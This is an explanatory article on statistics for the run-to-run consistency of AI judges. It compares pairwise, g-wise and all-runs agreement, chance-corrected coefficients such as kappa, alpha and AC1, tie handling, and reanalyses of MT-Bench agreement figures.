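Khatchadourian illustrates the effect with a system that gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. All k runs agree with probability 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The calculation extends to the other measures:

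| Runs | All-runs agreement | Expected pairwise agreement | Expected majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 82.0% | 90.0% |

The system is equally stable in every row. The pairwise figure is 0.9² + 0.1² however many pairs the evaluator averages. The majority share starts slightly above 90% because, in a small set of runs, the less likely verdict sometimes occurs more often and counts as the majority.

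All-runs figures are therefore comparable only when the number of runs is the same. In the replay study, local models ran eight times on each case and hosted models three times. On the data errors, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave the same decision in every run on 84% of cases. But GPT-OSS 20B had to match across eight runs and Claude Sonnet 4 across only three, so the equal figures suggest that GPT-OSS 20B was more stable. Some of that stability may come from the test software, which recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. Khatchadourian advises matching the number of runs across systems or accounting for the difference.

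No general formula converts a three-run figure into an eight-run figure, because how fast agreement falls as runs are added depends on how instability is spread over the items. Suppose one judge never changes its verdict on 80% of items and picks win or loss at random with equal probability on the other 20%. A second judge is slightly unstable on every item, giving its usual verdict with probability 94.7% and a single alternative otherwise.

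| | Unstable on a fifth of items | Slightly unstable on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pairwise agreement | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| All-runs agreement, 3 runs | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| All-runs agreement, 5 runs | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| All-runs agreement, 8 runs | 80.2% | 64.8% |

Three runs can't distinguish these judges, even with both measures, because each item has only two possible verdicts, so one measure determines the other. With more runs, the first judge's all-runs agreement levels off at 80%, the share of items on which its verdict never changes, while the second judge's keeps falling towards zero.

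In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the answers of ten models with those of a fixed baseline model on 500 prompts. It judged every comparison ten times at temperature 0, choosing A, B or tie each time. The average flip rate was 4.9% over all comparisons and about 40% over those where its verdict ever changed. Unanimous comparisons contribute no flips, so the verdict must have changed on about 4.9/40, or 12%, of comparisons, leaving all-runs agreement near 88%. If a flip means that two runs disagree, pairwise agreement was higher, at about 95%.

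Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs per judge. That would show instability better than two or three, but all-runs figures still wouldn't be comparable if one evaluator stopped at five and another at ten.

### Agreement among any g of the runs

Pairs and full sets are the two ends of a scale. Conger (1980), in *Integration and generalization of kappas for multiple raters*, described agreement as a continuum running from a pair of raters to all of them, and called any point on it g-wise agreement. The evaluator picks a group size g, looks at every possible group of g runs, and calculates the share of groups in which all the verdicts match. For an item with w wins, l losses and t ties in n runs, the share is

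[C(w, g) + C(l, g) + C(t, g)] / C(n, g),

where C(n, g) is the number of ways to choose g runs from n, and C(w, g) is zero if w is smaller than g. Setting g to 2 gives pairwise agreement, which *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) writes in the same form when setting out Fleiss's kappa. Setting g to n gives all-runs agreement.

For example, if seven of eight runs give the same verdict on an item and one differs, the runs form 56 groups of three. The run that differs is absent from 35 of those groups, so three-wise agreement is 62.5%. Pairwise agreement is 75%, four-wise agreement is 50%, and all-runs agreement is zero.

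Warrens gives an example in which four pathologists classified 30 breast lesions as atypical or not. They agreed in 163 of 180 pairs (90.6%), 103 of 120 groups of three (85.8%) and 25 of 30 groups of four (83.3%). Agreement never rises as the groups get larger, because a group can't be unanimous unless every smaller group inside it is too. The two-outcome formula also holds here if U is the agreement rate for groups of three: (1 + 2 × 103/120)/3 = 163/180.

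Like expected pairwise agreement, expected g-wise agreement doesn't depend on the total number of runs, so studies with different run counts can be compared using the same g. GPT-OSS 20B made the same decision in all eight runs on 42 of the 50 data errors. If each of the other eight cases had a single dissenting run, three-wise agreement would be (42 + 8 × 0.625)/50 = 94%. If those cases split as evenly as possible, it would be 84.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement across three runs is 84%, so GPT-OSS 20B's is higher in either case, but only slightly if the splits are even.

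An evaluator with the individual verdicts can calculate the exact value. Khatchadourian took a related approach in the follow-up, cutting eight-run records to three runs to check how much the number of runs affected the results. The systems still aren't fully comparable, because the models also differed in their settings and in the software that ran them.

The formulas for g-wise agreement average over groups of g raters. Warrens describes it as agreement when "g out of m raters" choose the same category, which is easy to misread as a threshold that an item either meets or misses. With only two categories, at least two of the four pathologists must agree on every lesion, so a threshold of two would give 100% instead of 90.6%.

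Some researchers use a threshold. Vanbelle and colleagues list "at least two of three observers agree" as one possible definition of agreement, which they call majority agreement. Five of the six items in the table meet it, for a score of 83.3%. The majority share, despite its similar name, is a different measure and is 77.8% for the same table.

### The total agreement rate

Much work on language models reports all-runs agreement under another name. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) introduced the total agreement rate, or TAR@N, in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, later published as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. TAR@N is the percentage of questions on which all N runs give the same answer, correct or not. The notation includes the number of runs, so a reader can see that TAR@10 and TAR@3 aren't comparable.

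The measure has two versions. TARr@N requires the raw text to match character for character, while TARa@N compares only the extracted answers, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". When GPT-4o had to pick the humorous edit of a band or film name, the extracted answers agreed across all ten runs on 95.2% of questions, but the full text did not match across all ten on any question. For an AI judge that returns win, loss or tie, TARa@N is the relevant version unless the wording of the explanation also matters.

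TAR@10 can be low even when most runs agree. On college mathematics, GPT-4o had a TARa@10 of 50%, meaning that all ten runs gave the same answer on half the questions. If one run out of ten had dissented on each of the other questions, pairwise agreement would have been 90% overall. We can't tell from the published rate whether the runs agreed that closely or much less.

TAR has a second meaning in Khatchadourian's follow-up, "toolpath agreement", which measures how often an agent uses the same sequence of tools. It is the share of runs that use the most common sequence. If three runs use three different sequences, toolpath agreement is 1/3, while a total agreement rate would be zero.

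### Which decision each measure suits

Pairwise agreement suits a judge that will run once. A developer who uses a single run to choose between two models mainly needs to know whether another run would have returned the same verdicts, and pairwise agreement estimates how often it would. Vanbelle and colleagues note that averaging over pairs is also the most popular definition of agreement for unordered categories, which makes results easier to compare with other work.

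All-runs agreement suits cases where even one differing verdict is a failure. A bank might need an agent to reach the same decision every time an auditor replays a case. If the auditor will replay it five times, the relevant figure is agreement over five runs, or five-wise agreement calculated from a larger set of runs. Warrens reserves agreement among all raters for researchers with extremely high demands, since one differing rating stops an item from counting as agreement.

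The same strictness can help find items to send to a human reviewer. An item with a 90/10 split passes as unanimous in 73% of three-run sets but only 43% of eight-run sets, so extra runs catch more of the unstable items. All-runs agreement then falls because detection has improved, even though the judge is no worse.

For most other purposes, full agreement is too strict. Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, notes that it penalises any number of dissenters equally, so most sets of ratings can count as complete disagreement. In Moss's example, ten raters split seven, two and one. This is total disagreement under the all-raters measure, although only three of the ten differ from the most common rating. Moss gives pairwise disagreement as 46 in 100, which includes pairing each rater with itself. Among the 45 pairs of different raters, 23 disagree, or 51.1%.

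Moss prefers to count departures from the most common rating, which is equivalent to using the majority share. This works well for an evaluator who will take the most common verdict as final and wants to know how many runs disagreed with it. It doesn't measure how often a second vote would give the same result. For an item with a 90/10 split, a majority vote over three runs returns the usual verdict 97.2% of the time, so two such votes match 94.6% of the time, compared with 82% for two single runs. For an item with a 50/50 split, two votes match only half the time, the same as two single runs.

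## How should an agreement figure be corrected for chance?

Chance-corrected coefficients nearly all have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance baseline) / (1 − chance baseline).

The numerator is the amount by which the runs' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. The result is 1 if the runs always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. In the six-item table, pairwise agreement is 11/18 and the baseline from pooled shares is 7/18, so the coefficient is (11 − 7)/(18 − 7) = 4/11, or 0.364.

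Vanbelle and colleagues find these coefficients easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. One minus the coefficient equals the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The runs in the table disagree on 7 of 18 pairs, and random verdicts would disagree on 11, so the runs disagree 64% as often as random verdicts.

### The coefficients and their baselines

The best-known coefficients differ only in how they define chance.

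Bennett's S, also called the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, assumes uniform guessing.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters and calculates the agreement expected by chance from each rater's own shares of wins, losses and ties. Conger's version extends it to three or more raters by averaging observed agreement and expected agreement, each over all pairs of raters.

Scott's pi also compares two raters, but it pools their shares. Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more raters.

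Krippendorff's alpha uses the small-sample version of the pooled baseline.

The baseline in Gwet's AC1 falls as one outcome becomes more common. Its formula is Σp(1 − p)/(K − 1), where K is the number of outcomes. This is equivalent to using how evenly the verdicts are spread to estimate how often the judge guesses, then assuming that guesses match one time in K. In the six-item table, Σp(1 − p) is 11/18, so the baseline is 11/36.

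| Coefficient | Definition of chance | Baseline | Value for the six-item table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | pooled shares | 38.9% | 0.364 |
| Conger's kappa | each run's own shares | 37.0% | 0.382 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled shares, small-sample adjustment | 35.3% | 0.399 |
| S (Brennan–Prediger) | uniform guessing | 33.3% | 0.417 |
| AC1 | guessing estimated from the spread of verdicts | 30.6% | 0.440 |

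Fleiss's kappa and alpha are the natural choices for repeated runs of one judge under the same conditions. Vanbelle and colleagues note that researchers more often use pooled shares for one observer's repeated ratings, and that statisticians often advise using each observer's own shares to compare different observers. Conger's version of kappa treats random differences between the runs' shares as real, which lowers the chance baseline and raises the coefficient.

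For a panel of different AI judges, *mimeo* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges and Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel.

Alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly equal when the data set is large. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) gives the exact relation as alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa)/N, where N is the total number of verdicts. The difference is 0.035 with 18 verdicts and would be about 0.0004 with 1,500 verdicts (500 items and three runs).

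### Missing verdicts

Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, as often happens with AI judges. In Tan and colleagues' test, PandaLM-7B gave no readable verdict in 62 of 700 games.

Suppose the software couldn't read run 3's tie on item 6, where the other two runs gave a win and a loss. Alpha keeps those two verdicts and weights each item by its number of verdicts. Items 4 and 5 each have three verdicts and a disagreement rate of 2/3, and item 6 has two verdicts and a rate of 1. Observed disagreement is (3 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1)/17 = 35.3%. The remaining verdicts are 9 wins, 6 losses and 2 ties, so chance disagreement is 1 − (9 × 8 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(17 × 16) = 61.8%. Alpha is 1 − 0.353/0.618 = 0.429.

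If the evaluator had dropped item 6 instead, alpha would be 0.576. Dropping incomplete items makes a judge look more consistent whenever its unreadable verdicts fall mostly on items where it is unstable. Fleiss's kappa can also handle missing verdicts, since *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) gives a version for a varying number of raters.

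### Correcting all-runs agreement

The same correction works for all-runs agreement if the baseline is the probability that all runs match by chance. For three runs with pooled shares, this probability is Σp³. In the six-item table, all-runs agreement is 1/2 and Σp³ is 1/6, so the corrected figure is (1/2 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = 0.400.

*Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* (Rapallo, 2022) explains that Conger's kappa also has a g-wise form, which applies the same formula to groups of g raters instead of pairs.

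The two measures still differ after the correction. All-runs agreement is lower than pairwise agreement before it (50% against 61.1%) but higher afterwards (0.400 against 0.364). Tables A and B, which have the same outcome shares and the same all-runs agreement, both have a corrected all-runs figure of 0.400, but their corrected pairwise figures are 0.455 and 0.182.

The reason is that only pairwise agreement distinguishes a two-against-one split from three different verdicts. With U and D as before (the shares of items on which all three runs agree and all three differ), pairwise agreement is (1 + 2U − D)/3. If U₀ and D₀ are the values expected by chance, this gives

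corrected all-runs agreement = 1 − (1 − U)/(1 − U₀),

corrected pairwise agreement = 1 − [2(1 − U) + D]/[2(1 − U₀) + D₀].

In the six-item table, items without full agreement are 60% as common as expected by chance. But items with three different verdicts are as common as expected by chance (1/6 of items, both observed and expected), which lowers the pairwise figure.

With two outcomes and three runs, D and D₀ are both zero, so the two corrected figures are identical. This is the equivalence in the title of Warrens's paper, and it doesn't hold for more than three runs. For example, the earlier judge returns a win 90% of the time on half the items and 10% of the time on the rest, and otherwise returns a loss. Its corrected pairwise agreement is 0.64 for any number of runs, but its corrected all-runs agreement falls from 0.64 for three runs to 0.43 for eight. Correcting for chance therefore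 doesn't make all-runs figures from different numbers of runs comparable.

### Giving partial credit for near misses

All the coefficients so far treat a change from win to tie as seriously as a change from win to loss. Weighted coefficients assign each kind of disagreement a size between 0 and 1. There are two common schemes, shown here for three ordered outcomes:

| Verdicts in two runs | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
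|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win and tie, or loss and tie | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Win and loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted coefficient is one minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Of the 18 pairs in the six-item table, six contain a tie and either a win or a loss, and one contains a win and a loss. With linear weights, the observed weighted disagreement is (6 × 1/2 + 1)/18 = 22.2%.

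By chance, a win meets a loss with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3, and a tie meets a different verdict with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/18. Linear weights count the second case as half a disagreement, so the expected disagreement is 1/3 + 5/36 = 0.472. The observed weighted disagreement is 0.222, which gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 0.222/0.472 = 0.529. Kappa is 0.655 with quadratic weights and 0.364 without weights.

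Weighting doesn't always raise the figure. Suppose a second judge's verdicts on six items are WWW, WWW, LLL, TTT, WWL and LLW. It has the same outcome shares as the first judge, but whenever its verdict on an item changes, it switches between a win and a loss.

| | Six-item table | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.364 | 0.636 |
| Linear weights | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.655 | 0.448 |

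The second judge appears more consistent than the first without weights, equally consistent under linear weights, and less consistent under quadratic weights. An evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results.

According to Rapallo, linear weights make kappa a weighted average of the kappas obtained by merging neighbouring outcomes. Three outcomes give two such kappas, one for whether A won and one for whether A lost. In the six-item table these are 0.556 and 0.500, and the linearly weighted kappa of 0.529 lies between them. Rapallo also describes how quadratic weights make kappa equivalent to an intraclass correlation, a standard reliability measure for numerical scores. But under quadratic weights, a change from win to loss counts twice as much as a change from win to tie followed by one from tie to loss.

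Alpha also works with ordered outcomes, and AC1 has a weighted version called AC2. Weights are hard to apply to all-runs agreement, and Rapallo says evaluators would need new weighting schemes for it.

### Is a tie halfway between a win and a loss?

Both schemes place a tie exactly in the middle. The best argument for this is that many evaluations already score verdicts that way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rates models from nearly 1.8 million head-to-head votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. If a win scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, linear disagreement is the average change in an item's score between two runs, while quadratic weights have no such direct interpretation. In the six-item table, the average change is 0.222 points.

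The case against is that a tie may not mean the two sides are evenly matched. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes comparing two models' answers. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. When the researchers skipped those updates, the ratings predicted later votes better in 11 of 12 tests, by 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though the later votes included ties.

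They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the questions. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were slightly less common among the most unequal pairs.

This argument is stronger for ratings than for weights. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, the tie is little evidence of which model is better overall. But the two answers may still be equally good, in which case a tie is a sensible midpoint between a win and a loss for that item.

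The midpoint is harder to defend when "tie" covers different judgements. The vote-based ratings in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* give each side half a win for "both are bad" as well as for an ordinary tie, and an AI judge might return a tie because it can't decide. A change from "A wins" to "I can't tell" is not obviously half of a change to "B wins", so it is best to report the weighted figure beside the unweighted one, along with how often the winner was reversed (here, in 1 of 18 pairs).

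### High agreement with a low kappa

When one outcome dominates, kappa can be low even though the runs nearly always agree. This is known as the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. Suppose two runs agree on 90% of items. The coefficients then depend on the outcome shares as follows:

| Shares of wins, losses and ties | Fleiss's kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
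| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 95%, 2.5%, 2.5% | −0.04 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative to kappa, such as AC1, once one outcome exceeds about 60%, based on cases with two raters and two outcomes. In the table, kappa has barely fallen at 60% but drops quickly above 80%.

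Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault, and Moons and Vandervieren summarise the two sides. Gwet objects that the pooled baseline uses every verdict to estimate chance agreement, as if the raters had made all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve for any measure when the subjects are very similar.

The last row of the table supports Kraemer's position. Two runs over 100 items produce 200 verdicts, of which only 10 are losses or ties. The runs disagree on 10 items, and each disagreement needs at least one loss or tie, so the judge never repeated a loss or a tie on the same item. The near-zero kappa correctly reflects that the judge can't reliably pick out the unusual items, even though it's also correct that a rerun would return the same verdict 90% of the time.

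Neither S nor AC1 reveals that weakness. If a judge ignored the items and drew its verdicts at random from these 95/2.5/2.5 shares, two runs would agree 90.4% of the time. Kappa would be zero, but S would be 0.86 and AC1 0.90.

Zhao and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence for AC1 and S. In their bar-length experiment, they estimated true reliability by subtracting the matches that came from guessing. With the most uneven distribution, 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, compared with 0.56 for S, 0.62 for AC1 and 0.04 for Cohen's kappa. Kappa was also too low with an even split, at 0.37 against a true value of 0.55. Across all conditions, raw agreement tracked true reliability more closely than any corrected coefficient did.

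These results show that kappa is a poor estimate of how often people agree because they know the answer. They don't show that AC1 or S could identify a judge that picks verdicts at random with very unequal probabilities, since the participants were looking at the bars and mostly trying to answer correctly.

The simplest remedy is to report the outcome shares with the raw agreement. A reader who also knows the number of verdicts can then calculate Fleiss's kappa, alpha, S and AC1. *ragR* (2026), which compares automated grades of AI answers with human ones, similarly reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together because positive grades predominate on some of its measures.

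Agreement can also be calculated separately for each outcome, a measure Vanbelle and colleagues call specific agreement. It is the probability that a second run returns a given verdict if the first run did. In the six-item table it is 77.8% for wins, 66.7% for losses and zero for ties. The average of these figures, weighted by each outcome's share of the verdicts, is the overall agreement of 61.1%.

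### A guessing model that leads to S

Moss defends S with a model in which a judge guesses only when it doesn't know the correct verdict, as in the occasional-guessing model. The quantity to estimate is the knowledge coefficient, Moss's term for the probability that two judges both know the correct verdict.

Call that probability ν and suppose that guesses are uniform over K outcomes. If both judges know the answer, they agree. If at least one of them guesses, they match with probability 1/K, because a uniform guess matches any verdict that often. Pairwise agreement is therefore ν + (1 − ν)/K, and solving for ν gives

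ν = (pairwise agreement − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K),

which is S. In the six-item table ν is 0.417, so both runs "knew" the answer in 41.7% of pairs. A third of the remaining 58.3% matched by luck, which adds 19.4 points and brings the total to 61.1%.

If judges instead guess each outcome as often as it is correct, a pair with at least one guess matches with probability Σp². The same derivation then gives Fleiss's kappa. The choice between S and kappa therefore depends on how often the judge guesses each outcome.

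Moss tested the coefficients in simulations that broke these assumptions. When the mix of correct answers was far from the mix of guesses, Fleiss's kappa missed the true value by 0.07 to 0.35 on average, depending on the scenario. The average error for S never exceeded 0.04. Moss recommends reporting S together with Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa.

Moss limits the model to cases with a true answer and excludes, for example, disagreements between film reviewers. Asking which of two factual answers is correct meets that condition, but asking which of two poems is better may not. An AI judge's guesses also needn't be uniform or vary between runs. If a judge returned "tie" every time it was unsure, its runs would agree completely and S would be 1, even though some verdicts were guesses.

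### Does the coefficient describe the judge or the items?

Changing the items can change kappa even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. The earlier judge, which chooses between two outcomes and returns the favoured verdict on each item 90% of the time, has a pairwise agreement of 82% whatever the items are. Its kappa is 0.64 if half the items favour A, 0.39 if 90% do, and zero if all do.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, criticizes some other reliability statistics more strongly. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-point checklists, marking each point as present or absent. The software could read its verdicts on 180 of the 210 answers. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong.

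Zhu then calculated KR-20, which is high when answers that satisfy one checklist point tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that never erred would also have scored 0.52, so this figure should not be taken as the judge's reliability.

The near-match was partly luck. KR-20 would have averaged 0.470 if the judge's errors had been independent, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it. In a simulation, Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This happens because KR-20 is calculated from one pass by one judge, which gives no way to separate the judge's errors from the differences between answers.

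Zhu did not test kappa or alpha, and only part of the criticism applies to them. Repeated runs provide variation that comes from the judge. A judge that never erred would agree with itself on every item, so its kappa would be 1, not 0.52, as long as the correct verdicts varied. But kappa depends on the mix of items, as the 90% judge shows.

Zhu also points out that reruns with one prompt measure only the randomness of sampling. Testing whether verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions requires several wordings, and testing whether they are right requires correct labels. Zhu recommends reporting any reliability ratio together with how much the items vary, and criticises a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

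### Are 0.6 and 0.8 meaningful cut-offs?

The most widely used scale, from Landis and Koch, labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Moons and Vandervieren say that the scale rests on personal experience with Cohen's kappa for two raters and two outcomes. Researchers still apply the scale to AI, as in *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images.

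The labels depend heavily on the choice of coefficient. Agreement in the six-item table is "fair" by Fleiss's kappa, "moderate" by AC1 or linear weights, and "substantial" by quadratic weights. The same thing happens with real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1 because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

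A fixed cut-off also requires different levels of agreement from different judges. To reach a Fleiss's kappa of 0.8, a judge with equal outcome shares needs pairwise agreement of 86.7%, while a judge with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% needs 96.3%.

Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart-rate recordings. Fleiss's kappa was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.67, which runs from the bottom of "fair" into "substantial".

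Gwet's solution is to choose a label based on how confidently the data support it. Moons and Vandervieren apply a version of this by resampling the items 10,000 times and recalculating the coefficient each time. They then assign the highest label that at least 95% of the samples reach. In their example, three teachers graded six students' answers, and a generalised kappa came to 0.692, or "substantial". Only 88.5% of the samples reached 0.61, the minimum for that label, and the highest label to pass the 95% test was "fair".

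A cut-off is easier to justify if it is based on the decision at hand. A developer who can accept a different verdict on 5% of items in a rerun needs pairwise agreement of 95%. That corresponds to Fleiss's kappa of 0.93 if wins, losses and ties are equally common, but only 0.73 if their shares are 90%, 5% and 5%.

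## What do ties do to an agreement figure?

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time if ties count and 85% if they don't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reported both figures. Six models answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. For the first turn, the 66% is based on 1,343 comparisons of a GPT-4 verdict with a human vote, and the 85% on the 859 in which both picked a winner.

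The two figures still differ after correction for chance. Uniform guessing gives a baseline of 1/3 with ties and 1/2 without them, so the corrected values are (0.66 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.49 and (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. The figures differ because 0.66 is how often GPT-4 and a person give the same one of three verdicts, while 0.85 is how often they choose the same winner when both choose one.

### Four kinds of pair

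Any two verdicts on an item either name the same winner, are both ties, include exactly one tie, or name opposite winners. The shares of these four kinds of pair determine the agreement figure under each common rule for ties:

ties counted = same winner + both ties

ties dropped = same winner / (same winner + opposite winners)

ties match anything = 1 − opposite winners.

Zheng and colleagues published the number of comparisons behind each percentage, which is enough to estimate the four shares. The table also includes Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models.

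| Verdicts compared | Same winner | Both ties | One tie | Opposite winners | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, MT-Bench | 54% | 12% | 24% | 10% | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 54% | 9% | 24% | 13% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 comparing answers and GPT-4 scoring them one at a time, MT-Bench | 56% | 14% | 28% | 2% | 70% | 97% |
| GPT-4 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 55% | 9% | 28% | 8% | 64% | 87% |
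| Claude-v1 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 40% | 13% | 39% | 8% | 53% | 84% |

Most of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the experts was over whether there was a winner. Of the comparisons that at least one of them called a tie, both called a tie in only about 32%. Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, since the voting page included a request to use the tie button sparingly and GPT-4's prompt had no such request.

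The third row compares GPT-4's verdicts when it scored answers separately with its verdicts when it compared them directly. GPT-4 almost never reversed its winner between the two methods, but the methods often differed on ties. Their agreement is therefore 97% when ties are dropped and 70% when they are counted.

Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement with users was 11 points higher than Claude-v1's with ties counted, but only 3 points higher without them (87% against 84%). The two models contradicted users about equally often. Claude-v1 had lower agreement with ties counted mainly because many more of its comparisons had a tie from either the model or the user but not both. Dropping ties leaves only 48% of comparisons for Claude-v1 and 63% for GPT-4.

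Even the well-known finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than people agreed with each other depends partly on whether ties are counted. For the first turn, it holds with or without ties. For the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, compared with 82% between people, but with ties the figures are 66% and 67%.

### Whose ties are dropped?

"Excluding ties" can mean dropping the items that a human called a tie, the pairs of verdicts that contain a tie, or every item on which any run returned a tie. The six-item table at the start shows how much the choice matters. Of its 18 pairs of verdicts, 11 have the same winner, 6 have one tie and 1 has opposite winners.

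| Rule | Pairs counted | Pairwise agreement | Baseline from pooled shares | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count ties as a third outcome | 18 | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0.364 |
| Drop pairs that contain a tie | 12 | 91.7% | 52.0% | 0.826 |
| Drop items with a tie in any run | 9 | 100% | 55.6% | 1.000 |
| Let a tie match anything | 18 | 94.4% | 66.7% | 0.833 |

The third rule removes all three items on which this judge was unstable. It also removes more items as the number of runs grows. If a judge has a 20% chance of returning a tie on every item, independently in each run, then on average 51% of items will have no tie after three runs and 17% after eight. Tie-excluded figures from different numbers of runs may therefore describe very different sets of items.

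### A gap that chance doesn't explain

Mixing the rules can make a judge look much worse than chance correction alone would. *Reliability without Validity* compares 21 judges with human labels on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The judges give the same verdict as the human label 79% to 85% of the time (exact match), but their Cohen's kappa ranges from 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which it puts at about 1/3.

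The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With a baseline of 1/3, an exact match of 0.85 gives (0.85 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.775, not the 0.48 that the paper associates with it. In general, if a is the agreement and e the baseline, the correction lowers the figure by

a − (a − e)/(1 − e) = e(1 − a)/(1 − e).

Chance correction lowers agreement by half the error rate when the baseline is 1/3 and by the whole error rate when it is 1/2. For a judge with 85% exact match, it should therefore lower the figure by 7.5 or 15 points. A corrected figure of 0.48 would require a baseline of 71%, which would mean that a single verdict made up about 83% of the total.

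A change of denominator probably explains much of the rest. The exact-match figure leaves out all comparisons that the human called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. The paper never states this outright, but it describes the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie, uses a three-outcome baseline, and describes its agreement values as covering the full benchmark.

The published numbers also fit this reading. *JudgeProfile* took 4,000 comparisons from the MT-Bench human votes, and 900 of them (22.5%) were ties. If the same share applies here and the judge never returns a tie, GPT-4o-mini's exact match of 0.809 means it matches 0.775 × 0.809 = 62.7% of all the labels. If the other labels and the judge's verdicts both divide evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.775 = 38.75%, and kappa is (0.627 − 0.3875)/(1 − 0.3875) = 0.391, close to the reported 0.396.

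| Judge | Exact match | Kappa expected without human ties | Kappa expected with human ties | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.576 | 0.364 | 0.376 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.606 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 0.618 | 0.391 | 0.396 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.686 | 0.434 | 0.440 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.440 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.442 | 0.511 |

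The last two judges do better than expected, which would happen if they returned some ties and these often matched human ties.

Krippendorff's alpha provides a second check because it calculates chance agreement from the judge's and human's pooled verdict shares. When a judge never returns a tie and a human does so 22.5% of the time, alpha is about 0.02 below kappa. GPT-4o-mini's reported alpha is 0.376, exactly 0.02 below its kappa. On RewardBench, where the human labels include no ties, the paper's alpha and kappa are identical to three decimal places for every judge.

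For GPT-4o-mini, chance correction without ties would account for 19 of the 41 points, and adding the human ties back for roughly the other 22. Kappa is low in large part because judges pick a winner where a person saw a tie.

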